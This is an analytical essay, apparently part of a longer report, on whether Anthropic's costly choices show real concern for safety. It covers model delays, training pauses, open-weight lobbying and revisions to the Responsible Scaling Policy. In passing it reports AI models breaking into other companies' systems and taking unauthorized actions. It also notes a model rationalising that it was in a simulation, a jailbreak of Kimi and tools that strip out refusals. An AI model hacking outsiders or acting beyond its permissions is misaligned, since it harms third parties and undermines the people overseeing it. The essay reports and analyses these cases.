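The ratings in the last column are judgements, and the one for the biological safeguards rests on a comparison with competitors. Amodei said that the filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models. If so, other companies in the same market have concluded that looser filters are better for business. Anthropic accepts this disadvantage every day, and most of the people it annoys are paying customers rather than an admiring public. This is about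 as close to a clean test of motive as anything on the list, although a company that feared lawsuits more than its competitors do might make the same choice.

Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had come at substantial cost, though he thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them. The nine decisions are also not independent evidence, because a single strategy of winning customers and staff through a reputation for safety could produce most of them. If they were independent, and each were as informative as the quiet delay in the earlier table, the odds that Anthropic was safety-driven would be 3⁹ to 1, or nearly 20,000 to 1. Amodei also chose which decisions to include, just as Calvin had.

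Amodei calls that strategy the "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and rivals copy it because it attracts good people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. But if the market rewards responsible practices this strongly, a commercial company has good reason to adopt them too. The better the race to the top works, the less adopting a practice reveals about a company's motives, even though the public gets more safety.

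The strategy also weakens the first four items on Calvin's list as evidence. Amodei believes that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it is at the frontier, so a sincere Anthropic would buy chips and speed up its research just as a greedy one would. Neither critics nor supporters can learn much about its motives from those actions. The public may still object to the racing itself, because a company's sincere belief that it must lead can be dangerous if it is wrong.

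The letter to Congress is probably the most important item in the exchange for judging whether to trust Anthropic. In it, Anthropic blamed the hacking incidents on a misconfigured test rather than on the model's goals, a more comfortable explanation for a company selling the model. In its less flattering published account of the summer's incidents, Anthropic wrote that the Mythos 5 model had shown "motivated reasoning" by continuing to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Candour conflicted with commercial interest here, and Anthropic's first answer to legislators leaned towards its commercial interest. The company later corrected the letter, and Amodei publicly accepted criticism of it, both of which count in its favour. But a sacrifice such as refusing Chinese customers cannot cancel out the original lapse, because it is evidence about something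 else.

### Holding back finished models

The Mythos delay is the largest sacrifice listed here that bears directly on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited group of partners working on cyber-defence until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei said that releasing them to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that many companies used the time to secure their systems.

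The lead was worth a lot because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. By October, the company said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's lead over GLM in that skill lasted about eight months, and general customers could buy Mythos only in the last four. Anthropic would not have known in February how quickly others would catch up, but it had good reason to expect that they would.

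The delay could also have commercial explanations. Customers might have blamed Anthropic for a wave of attacks, and a model supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. A company short of computers might prefer to start with a few partners anyway. But the delay would have been profitable only if these benefits were worth more than several months of general sales, which seems unlikely. The decision is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic gave some weight to harm outside the company.

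An earlier case involved a smaller sacrifice but also less publicity. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Amodei ordered more tests even though competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round. After nearly a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay was short, but Amodei ordered the tests before anyone outside the company could praise the decision, and without knowing that the delay would last only a week.

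A company can withhold a model from customers without slowing down. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release its stronger Model 2, which it was already using internally. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought that a company that kept working internally while others slowed down would most likely reach AGI first. Anthropic gave up sales of Model 2, but a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers may gain more from faster research than it loses in sales. The 14-day wait is better evidence of motive, because it restricts the internal use that a racing company would value most.

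### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks following incidents of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features while the company tightened its security, and that reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their usual work.

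These pauses delayed both companies, but almost any company would have stopped to investigate after its product had hacked strangers. Lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers were reason enough, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Suppose 90% of safety-driven companies would pause, and 70% of commercial ones. A pause would then raise the probability that a company is safety-driven only from 50% to 56%. Anthropic's pause was longer than OpenAI's, but the length also depends on how much there is to repair, so this doesn't show which company cared more.

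OpenAI's treatment of its Astra models is more informative. In August it slowed the release of one version because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 28 September it halted the rollout of another, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. OpenAI said that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. By that stage a company has paid for the training and is about to start earning, so stopping costs it more than it would have earlier. But customers don't want agents that act without permission, so OpenAI could expect to lose business by selling one. The August decision is better evidence of concern for outsiders, because it was about what customers might do to other people.

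The same test applies to companies that announced no pause. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. That disclosure earns little credit. Anthropic, by contrast, reported its first incidents after reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs, though this came nine days after OpenAI's announcement had made the subject unavoidable. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company and blamed a misconfigured test. The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI both endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, which required almost no sacrifice. None of this proves that these companies are indifferent to safety. Using the invented figures above, failing to delay lowers the chance that a company is safety-driven only from 50% to 44%, and a company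 with a weaker model may have had less to pause.

By the autumn the reward for looking careful had also grown. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier development, and a company that ignored them risked losing staff to competitors. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attuned to safety without slowing so much that customers left. A week's delay to a model in early 2025, when few customers or politicians were asking for delays, is therefore stronger evidence of concern for safety than a week's delay in November 2026.

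Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also wanted companies to use the time to build serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. In Spence's example, education is useless except as a signal, and Autor explains in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, an MIT lecture note, that the information from such signals may not justify the resources society spends on them. A training delay can be worth far more than the information it conveys, but only if the company's defences are better by the end of it. Anthropic's January start date will be easier to judge if, before training begins, the company publishes its security and alignment goals for the six weeks and which of them it missed.

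## What companies ask governments to do

A company that delays its own training slows only itself. A law also restricts its competitors, and may hurt them more, so a company can ask for strict rules without giving anything up. Critics therefore accuse AI companies of using safety as cover for business most often over their lobbying. The accusation is relevant to weight security because a company that tells legislators that stolen weights are dangerous implies that published weights are too.

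### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, shapes rules to suit its own interests. The case against closed-model companies starts with prices. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has. When another developer publishes the weights of a model that is almost as good, customers can run it, paying only for the computing. The closed companies can't match that price, but they can tell governments that the published model is dangerous and ask for safety rules that its developer will struggle to meet.

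Such rules can hurt rivals even if they apply equally to everyone. If audits, tests and incident reports cost every developer a hypothetical $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its revenue on them at October's rate of sales, while a start-up with sales of $200 million would spend 25%. Developers of open models could not comply with some rules at all, because nobody can monitor every user of a published model or switch off every copy. A law that required either would in effect ban open models.

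The best-known advocate of this argument is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his warning about "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". He had earlier said that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." An opinion article in the Washington Examiner quotes this to support its claim that Anthropic wants to "pull the ladder up" by endorsing new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports.

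In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) describes a loop in which Anthropic releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on the dangers of capable models, and then demands "rules, auditors, and 'pacing' that only a handful of labs can afford". Trent accepts that AI agents pose real security problems, but he objects that Anthropic's remedy is "always more process around the firms that already won the last round".

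The argument is strongest when made without accusing anyone of lying. As in Commey's analysis of restricted access, a company may sincerely believe in a danger that it profits from describing, and true statements are more useful for lobbying than false ones.

### The dispute of July and August 2026

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of one kind of coding. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Four days after the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models, and that some officials had tried to do so before but colleagues worried about innovation had stopped them.

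According to PPC Land's summary of the Axios report, an unnamed source said that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. If true, this would support Sacks. However, PPC Land doesn't name the labs, and "allies" could include many people who don't speak for any company.

American officials then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. In the same period, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The headline went further than OpenAI's quoted position. OpenAI had warned about distillation, but its spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for evaluating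 new models.

On 24 July 2026, a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. About 25 companies signed at first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined that weekend. The copy on Microsoft's website now lists more than 200 signatories.

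Anthropic did not sign. Sacks wrote that "they won't stop until they kneecap open source", and the investor Bill Gurley said that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his goal. He was speaking only for Anthropic, so his denial does not show who, if anyone, had been proposing bans to the administration.

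The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models but backed off after the industry objected. In early August, the administration produced a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that some experts told Axios the framework could give Chinese competitors an advantage. Sacks continued his criticism, and by mid-August Fortune (2026) was reporting his complaint that Anthropic wanted rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

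### What each side asked for

The signatories and Anthropic disagreed less than they appeared to in the argument on X. Neither side publicly asked for a ban, and both accepted that some distillation is wrongful.

| Issue | The letter's signatories | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | No premature restrictions; protections tied to demonstrated harms | No blanket ban; mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed |
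| Distillation | No sweeping limits on a common technique; targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying | Government action to deter distillation on an industrial scale |
| Chip exports | No request | No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China; a crackdown on smuggling |
| Public support | More computing for start-ups and researchers; shared datasets and testing tools | No request |

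Amodei also disputed the letter's factual claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. For example, he said a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban depends on whether testers remove a model's safeguards first. An open model can pass with its safeguards in place, but if testers remove them, as any user of published weights could, every open model with a dangerous ability will fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a related criticism of Amodei's post, which praised only open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so readers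 could conclude that his praise would soon no longer apply to them. Amodei wrote that testing should decide whether the risk can be reduced, and pointed to research on training methods that might make open models safer. This is consistent with his denial that he wants a blanket ban, but his proposal could still keep the strongest open models off the market fairly soon.

Kimi K3 helps distinguish a safety rule from a protectionist one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the day before the letter appeared, British and American government institutes published a joint evaluation that found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. K3 was a serious commercial threat, yet on this evidence it might have passed a test of hacking ability. A company that only wanted to get rid of K3 would have done better to support the ban that officials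 were already considering. Amodei publicly called that ban useless against his main worries and asked for tests instead. But he may have expected the ban to fail, or the tests to rule out K3's successors, so this is only moderate evidence in Anthropic's favour.

Anthropic's requests to government on distillation match its commercial interest almost exactly. Its own enforcement works poorly because it often identifies distillers' accounts only after they have collected a lot of material, and the distillers replace them with new fake ones. Government action would protect Anthropic's product at public expense. Amodei argues on security grounds that distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. He may be right, but Anthropic would want the same policy for commercial reasons even if he were wrong.

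Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models made without it. Sanctions on Moonshot would also hurt American companies. PBS reported that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a product on one of Moonshot's models.

### Whose business each position suits

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia is the clearest case because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model and gains whenever more people can run one. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that users of open models matter more to Nvidia as future customers because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on it, partly by designing their own chips.

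Nvidia also has an interest in chip exports, which the letter doesn't mention. In July 2026 the American government allowed it to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers with a 25% surcharge but barred its newer Blackwell chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Some signatories might have been less willing to sign if the letter had asked for looser export rules. Leaving exports out let Nvidia lead a broad coalition on the question where it shared the other signatories' interests.

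Microsoft rents out computers and builds AI into its software, so cheap models bring it business and lower its costs. Replit sells coding tools based on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, was unusually frank in telling Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome".

It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed the letter, since they sell access to closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer. In June the government had effectively forced Anthropic's two best models off the market, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Signing also committed them to little, since the letter doesn't require anyone to publish a model. Amazon and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz signed too, although both have invested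 heavily in closed labs.

Anthropic's business model does not fully explain its refusal to sign. Two competitors with similar products decided that signing served them better, and refusing brought Anthropic a weekend of bad publicity and worse relations with much of the industry. A purely commercial company might well have signed and continued to lobby in private. But Anthropic also had more to gain from restrictions than the others did, because it depends more heavily than Google on selling access to models and was the alleged victim of Moonshot's distillation.

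The critics have interests as well. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Disqualifying everyone with a financial stake would leave hardly anyone in this dispute. Nearly all of the participants hold views that suit their businesses, so a company's position is very little evidence of its concern for the public, and the factual claims need to be checked by other means.

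### Meta's leaked and published models

Meta's history shows that the harm a leak does to a company depends on what the company sells. Before the 2023 leak, Meta had offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. A company that sold access to Llama would have lost its product, but Meta earned its money from advertising. It lost almost nothing and soon published the next version itself.

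When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open release didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business. He also argued that closing models would not keep them from China, because foreign spies could easily steal them from most technology companies. Earlier that year, RAND's researchers had also considered model weights vulnerable to theft, but they concluded that companies should guard them much better.

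He may have been right that theft was easy, but his conclusion suited a company with little to lose. It also required care in deciding what to publish, and Meta's record on that was poor. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta released the weights of its most advanced series of models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. It also mentions allegations that the Chinese military had used Meta's models, a use the licence forbade.

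By July 2026 Meta had largely abandoned Llama in favor of closed models called Muse. Zuckerberg nevertheless wrote in the Wall Street Journal that wide distribution would make AI safer and that leaving powerful closed models to a few large companies was more dangerous. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* calls his article an illustration of how little commitment advocacy can take. More capable models can do more harm, so Meta might have had a safety reason for keeping Muse closed, but Zuckerberg argued the opposite. The better explanation is that frontier models had become too expensive to give away. Zuckerberg may be sincere about openness, but after this change his argument doesn't help predict what Meta will do with its own weights.

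### Requests that could hurt the company making them

Anthropic's defenders answer the capture argument by citing cases where the company asked for something against its interest. Amodei's list of costly decisions includes supporting chip controls and refusing Chinese-controlled customers. Both are limited examples because they also hold back Chinese competitors. Trent notes that Anthropic left a large trade group because the group was too soft on chip controls, but chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may be available to American buyers such as Anthropic.

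In Massachusetts, OpenAI and Anthropic backed different versions of the same state bill, which allows a clearer comparison. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and publication of the findings, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those requirements. Both companies could afford the tests, so the stricter version might have helped either of them by burdening smaller rivals, but only Anthropic supported it. Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for that support, though, because lawsuits and embarrassing public findings are most likely to trouble companies with the most capable models.

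Anthropic has also asked for rules on weight security itself. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers of advanced models should have to protect their weights to a strong standard, test their defences and work with the government against major attackers. Closed companies would have to pay for this, including Anthropic, whose own standard at the time did not cover state-backed attackers. The effect on an open developer would depend on whether the rule required it to prevent theft only before release, which would cost it little, or to keep the weights secret permanently, which would put it out of business.

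Amodei's essay also proposed that the government should be able to block models that independent assessors found unacceptably dangerous. Soon afterwards, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide for nearly three weeks. The Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%.

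Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other companies' models had the same capability. The Next Web compares this with the argument for open weights, since in both cases restricting one model mainly deprives law-abiding users. But Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still monitor and withdraw, not publish one permanently. Its June proposal had also called for protection against arbitrary decisions. More importantly, Amodei asked again for mandatory testing on 27 July, after the shutdown had shown how much damage government control over releases could do.

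The bills in Congress also fit the capture argument poorly. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the act's full licensing scheme applies only to developers with very large revenues and AI spending. A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down models that they host, so it would not restrict published weights. These rules would burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while largely sparing their open competitors. The bills show that safety legislation need not favour closed companies, though they don't reveal Anthropic's motives, because legislators wrote them.

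Trent would reply that a regulator can move a threshold later. The type of threshold also matters. Amodei's June proposal used the computing power that goes into a model, which could cover a developer that spends heavily on training and then gives the model away. A revenue threshold would probably exempt that developer. An exemption based on revenue therefore protects small open developers better than one based on computing power, but does less to prevent danger.

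### Asking for a slower pace

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and the leaders of rival companies endorsed the call. President Trump was not persuaded, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trent said that an agreement among competitors to slow down would resemble a cartel.

A slowdown could benefit the companies, since each would save money on training without fearing that the others would overtake it. But a limit that applied only at the frontier would also help the developers behind them. Suppose that closed models are four months ahead of open ones, and that closed developers slow to half speed while open developers continue at full speed. The lead would shrink by half a month each month and disappear after eight months. A company that wanted to protect its position would not choose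 that policy alone.

Amodei's plan combines the slowdown with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would also slow the followers. Trent reads this as an attempt to slow everyone outside the club. The combination also makes sense for safety, because slowing the leading developers gains little time if a less careful one overtakes them. The plan's next step is to seek similar limits from China. If Anthropic supported binding limits on itself but never made serious concessions to get China to accept the same, the capture argument would become considerably stronger.

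Anthropic has allowed outside evaluators into the company without waiting for a law. A limit on the pace of AI development would be a much larger concession, and its October draft bill for Congress did not include one. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become legislation.

### From public essays to a draft bill

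The leaked draft is unusually good evidence because Anthropic wrote it for a few congressional offices rather than for the public. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They thought Anthropic was asking for too little regulation, whereas Sacks thought it wanted too much.

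Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino defended this as protection against abuse and compared it with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He thought Anthropic appeared to be putting its business interests first.

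The June shutdown gave Anthropic a good reason to fear arbitrary orders, and a court hearing is an ordinary safeguard against them. The shutdown also gave the company a strong commercial reason to make blocking difficult. Both motives lead to the same wording, so readers cannot tell from the clause which one prevailed.

The draft's treatment of state laws is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier public statements. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company criticised the White House's efforts to block state AI laws. Cimino said the company had accepted since 2024 that Congress could override state safety laws in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz did not consider the draft a very strong standard. Anthropic promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in areas such as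 setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. It also said it would reconsider the draft's threshold for catastrophic risk, which it had copied from California law.

The episode supports the suspicion that Anthropic softens its proposals when they become binding text. It doesn't support the simple version of the capture argument, in which Anthropic writes rules to crush open models. Anthropic said it was taking into account members of Congress who would not pass a law without limits on regulation. Even so, a reader of Amodei's essays would have expected a tougher opening proposal, and should give future essays less weight until the matching legislative text is public.

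Other companies' private drafts have not leaked in the same way, so a fair comparison is difficult, but their lobbying spending is public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That total doesn't show what they asked for, and the three disagree on many issues. It is also less than a third of the $26 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to a group supporting Trump.

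### Researchers without a model to sell

People outside Anthropic have also concluded that published weights are hard to keep safe. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, did so a year before the letter. They recommend that developers publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that they can control the risks, and not let ideology or commercial pressure decide. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a term for a method of removing refusals.

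CBS also describes a test by Mindgard, which sells protection for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the results. Over a week, its researchers got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. They manipulated the model's instructions rather than altering its weights, a technique that also works against closed models. But a company that keeps its weights private can notice the attack, ban the user and fix the weakness for everyone.

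People who agree about the risk can still disagree about policy. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for building up evidence through testing, rather than banning Chinese models or ignoring their dangers. This is close to Amodei's proposal, but it comes from analysts who don't sell models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, worries more about losing access. He told Axios that cutting off Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models much more freely than closed ones.

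The Astral Codex Ten essay also opposes an early ban. Its author belongs to the community most worried about superintelligent AI, so the essay is more informative than another statement from Nvidia. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives society some warning of each new danger. It predicts that criminals will probably use open models for hacking, but that the damage would alarm governments into acting long before it became catastrophic. It also argues that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that AI would probably double their effectiveness before multiplying it by 1,000, so a small attack would come first and prompt restrictions.

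The essay concedes that this might fail if AI improves so quickly, and bioterrorism remains so rare, that nobody attempts a small attack in the meantime. Amodei's biology example describes the same danger. If the first serious attack released a pandemic virus, a ban passed the next day would not recall the virus or the published weights.

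## Whether security promises have been kept

Few laws specify how AI companies must guard their weights, so most of what the companies owe the public comes from voluntary promises. A promise is easy to make, so making one is weak evidence of motive. Whether a company keeps it is better evidence when doing so would delay a product or require expensive security measures.

### The White House commitments

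The eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) are the earliest that most of the large companies share. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted them that July. Eight more companies followed in September and Apple in July 2024, but xAI never signed. In the third commitment, the companies agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to staff who needed it for their jobs, to establish a "robust insider threat detection program", and to keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

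The word "appropriately" left each company to decide how much security was enough. The companies didn't say which attackers they meant to stop, although American officials had warned that China might try to steal leading models, as GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out. The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than any then available. It included no penalties and gave outsiders no way to check whether a company had kept its security promises.

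The promise amounted to guarding weights as carefully as other trade secrets, so keeping it is little evidence that a company cares about the public. A company that broke it would have been careless even with its own property.

### How 16 companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what it promised.

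The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Weight security was the worst area, with an average of either 17% or 23%. The two figures differ because of one company, Palantir, which has a score of zero in the study's text and 100% in its table. Six of the large developers scored as follows:

| Company | Secure storage of weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited to relevant staff | Score on all 30 questions |
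|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No evidence | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No evidence | 80% |
| Google | No evidence | No evidence | Yes | 77% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No evidence | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | 67% |
| Meta | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | 67% |

A company that kept its security measures secret scored zero, the same as a company that had none. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 out of 100 companies have an insider threat programme and 15 of them describe it publicly. The other 85 companies all score zero, but 45 of them, or 53%, have a programme. A zero would therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a company has a programme only from 60% to 53%. The effect is similar whenever most companies with good security don't disclose it. Some of the 16 companies also develop few models of their own, and Meta published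 the weights of its best models at the time, so it had little to guard after release.

Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security would help thieves, but they argue that at least one company had published enough to earn a point on each of the weight-security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. The companies were much more forthcoming about their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, a kind of disclosure that the researchers note the market rewards.

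The companies' own accounts are weak evidence that they complied. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people to report security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. In an email published by the Brennan Center (2025), an American law and policy institute, Amazon said it was still investing in safety and security "in line with those commitments". Its examples were testing, industry partnerships and work on labelling AI-generated content.

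The low scores are evidence that the companies gave the public little proof of weight security, but they don't show that any company broke its promise. Two months after the White House announcement, Anthropic made a more detailed promise that would be easier to check.

### Anthropic's first promises

That promise was the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has since rewritten the policy twice and amended it several times.

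| Version | Thieves that ASL-3 security should stop | If adequate safeguards were not ready | If rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Non-state attackers; states should face significant expense | Anthropic would pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Most attackers, but not states that specifically target Anthropic | Anthropic would not train or release the model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards |
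| May 2025 | The same, minus insiders who can get access to systems that process weights | The same | The same |
| February 2026 | ASL-3 remains the minimum; stronger security is a recommendation to the industry | Anthropic would publish its reasoning and decide | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

The 2023 version is useful evidence of motive because Anthropic gave different reasons for protecting different models. It did not think merely possessing its models of the time posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it would still treat their weights as core intellectual property, as it had promised the White House. It justified the stricter ASL-3 standard by the harm a thief could do with a more dangerous model. Since commercial interest already explained the basic protection, Anthropic could best show concern for the public by keeping its promises about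 ASL-3 and higher levels, but it later revised those promises.

When Anthropic judged how dangerous its models were, it also would not use other companies' models as an excuse by counting them as part of the existing danger, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was a case such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments and, as far as possible, making its case in public.

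### The 2024 rewrite

Anthropic used a footnote in October 2024 to reverse its position on rivals, and kept the footnote in its May 2025 policy. It reasoned that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little to the danger, so Anthropic might lower its standards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

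The rewrite also narrowed the purpose of the security measures. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that "containment" in the earlier version covered both theft and a model copying itself to outside machines. The new security standard covered only theft. Anthropic was already doing what some of the requirements called for. It expected ASL-3 to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks, but it had already said in May 2024 that about 8% did.

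Alongside the new policy, Anthropic published a list of its lapses from the first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them. That reason is sensible, and few companies would have volunteered a three-day delay, but Anthropic still loosened its own deadline after missing it.

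In a change that got less attention, Anthropic removed a promise it had made in 2023. It had said that before training a model that needed ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, the next level of danger, and the tests that would give warning of it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the main version history didn't mention the removal, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which the policy did not set out in detail.

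### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider who had access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic called this "a minor revision". Whether it was minor depends largely on how many employees could request access, and Anthropic did not give a number.

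Anthropic argued that theft contributed little to the two dangers that called for ASL-3: amateurs making weapons, and AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Although an amateur is unlikely to recruit a spy inside Anthropic, someone else might steal the model for its commercial value and then sell or leak it to people who could not have stolen it themselves. Criminal gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account, and Anthropic still claimed to be highly protected against gangs. The standard also had to remain adequate until models reached the next threshold, when they would be much more useful to a thief.

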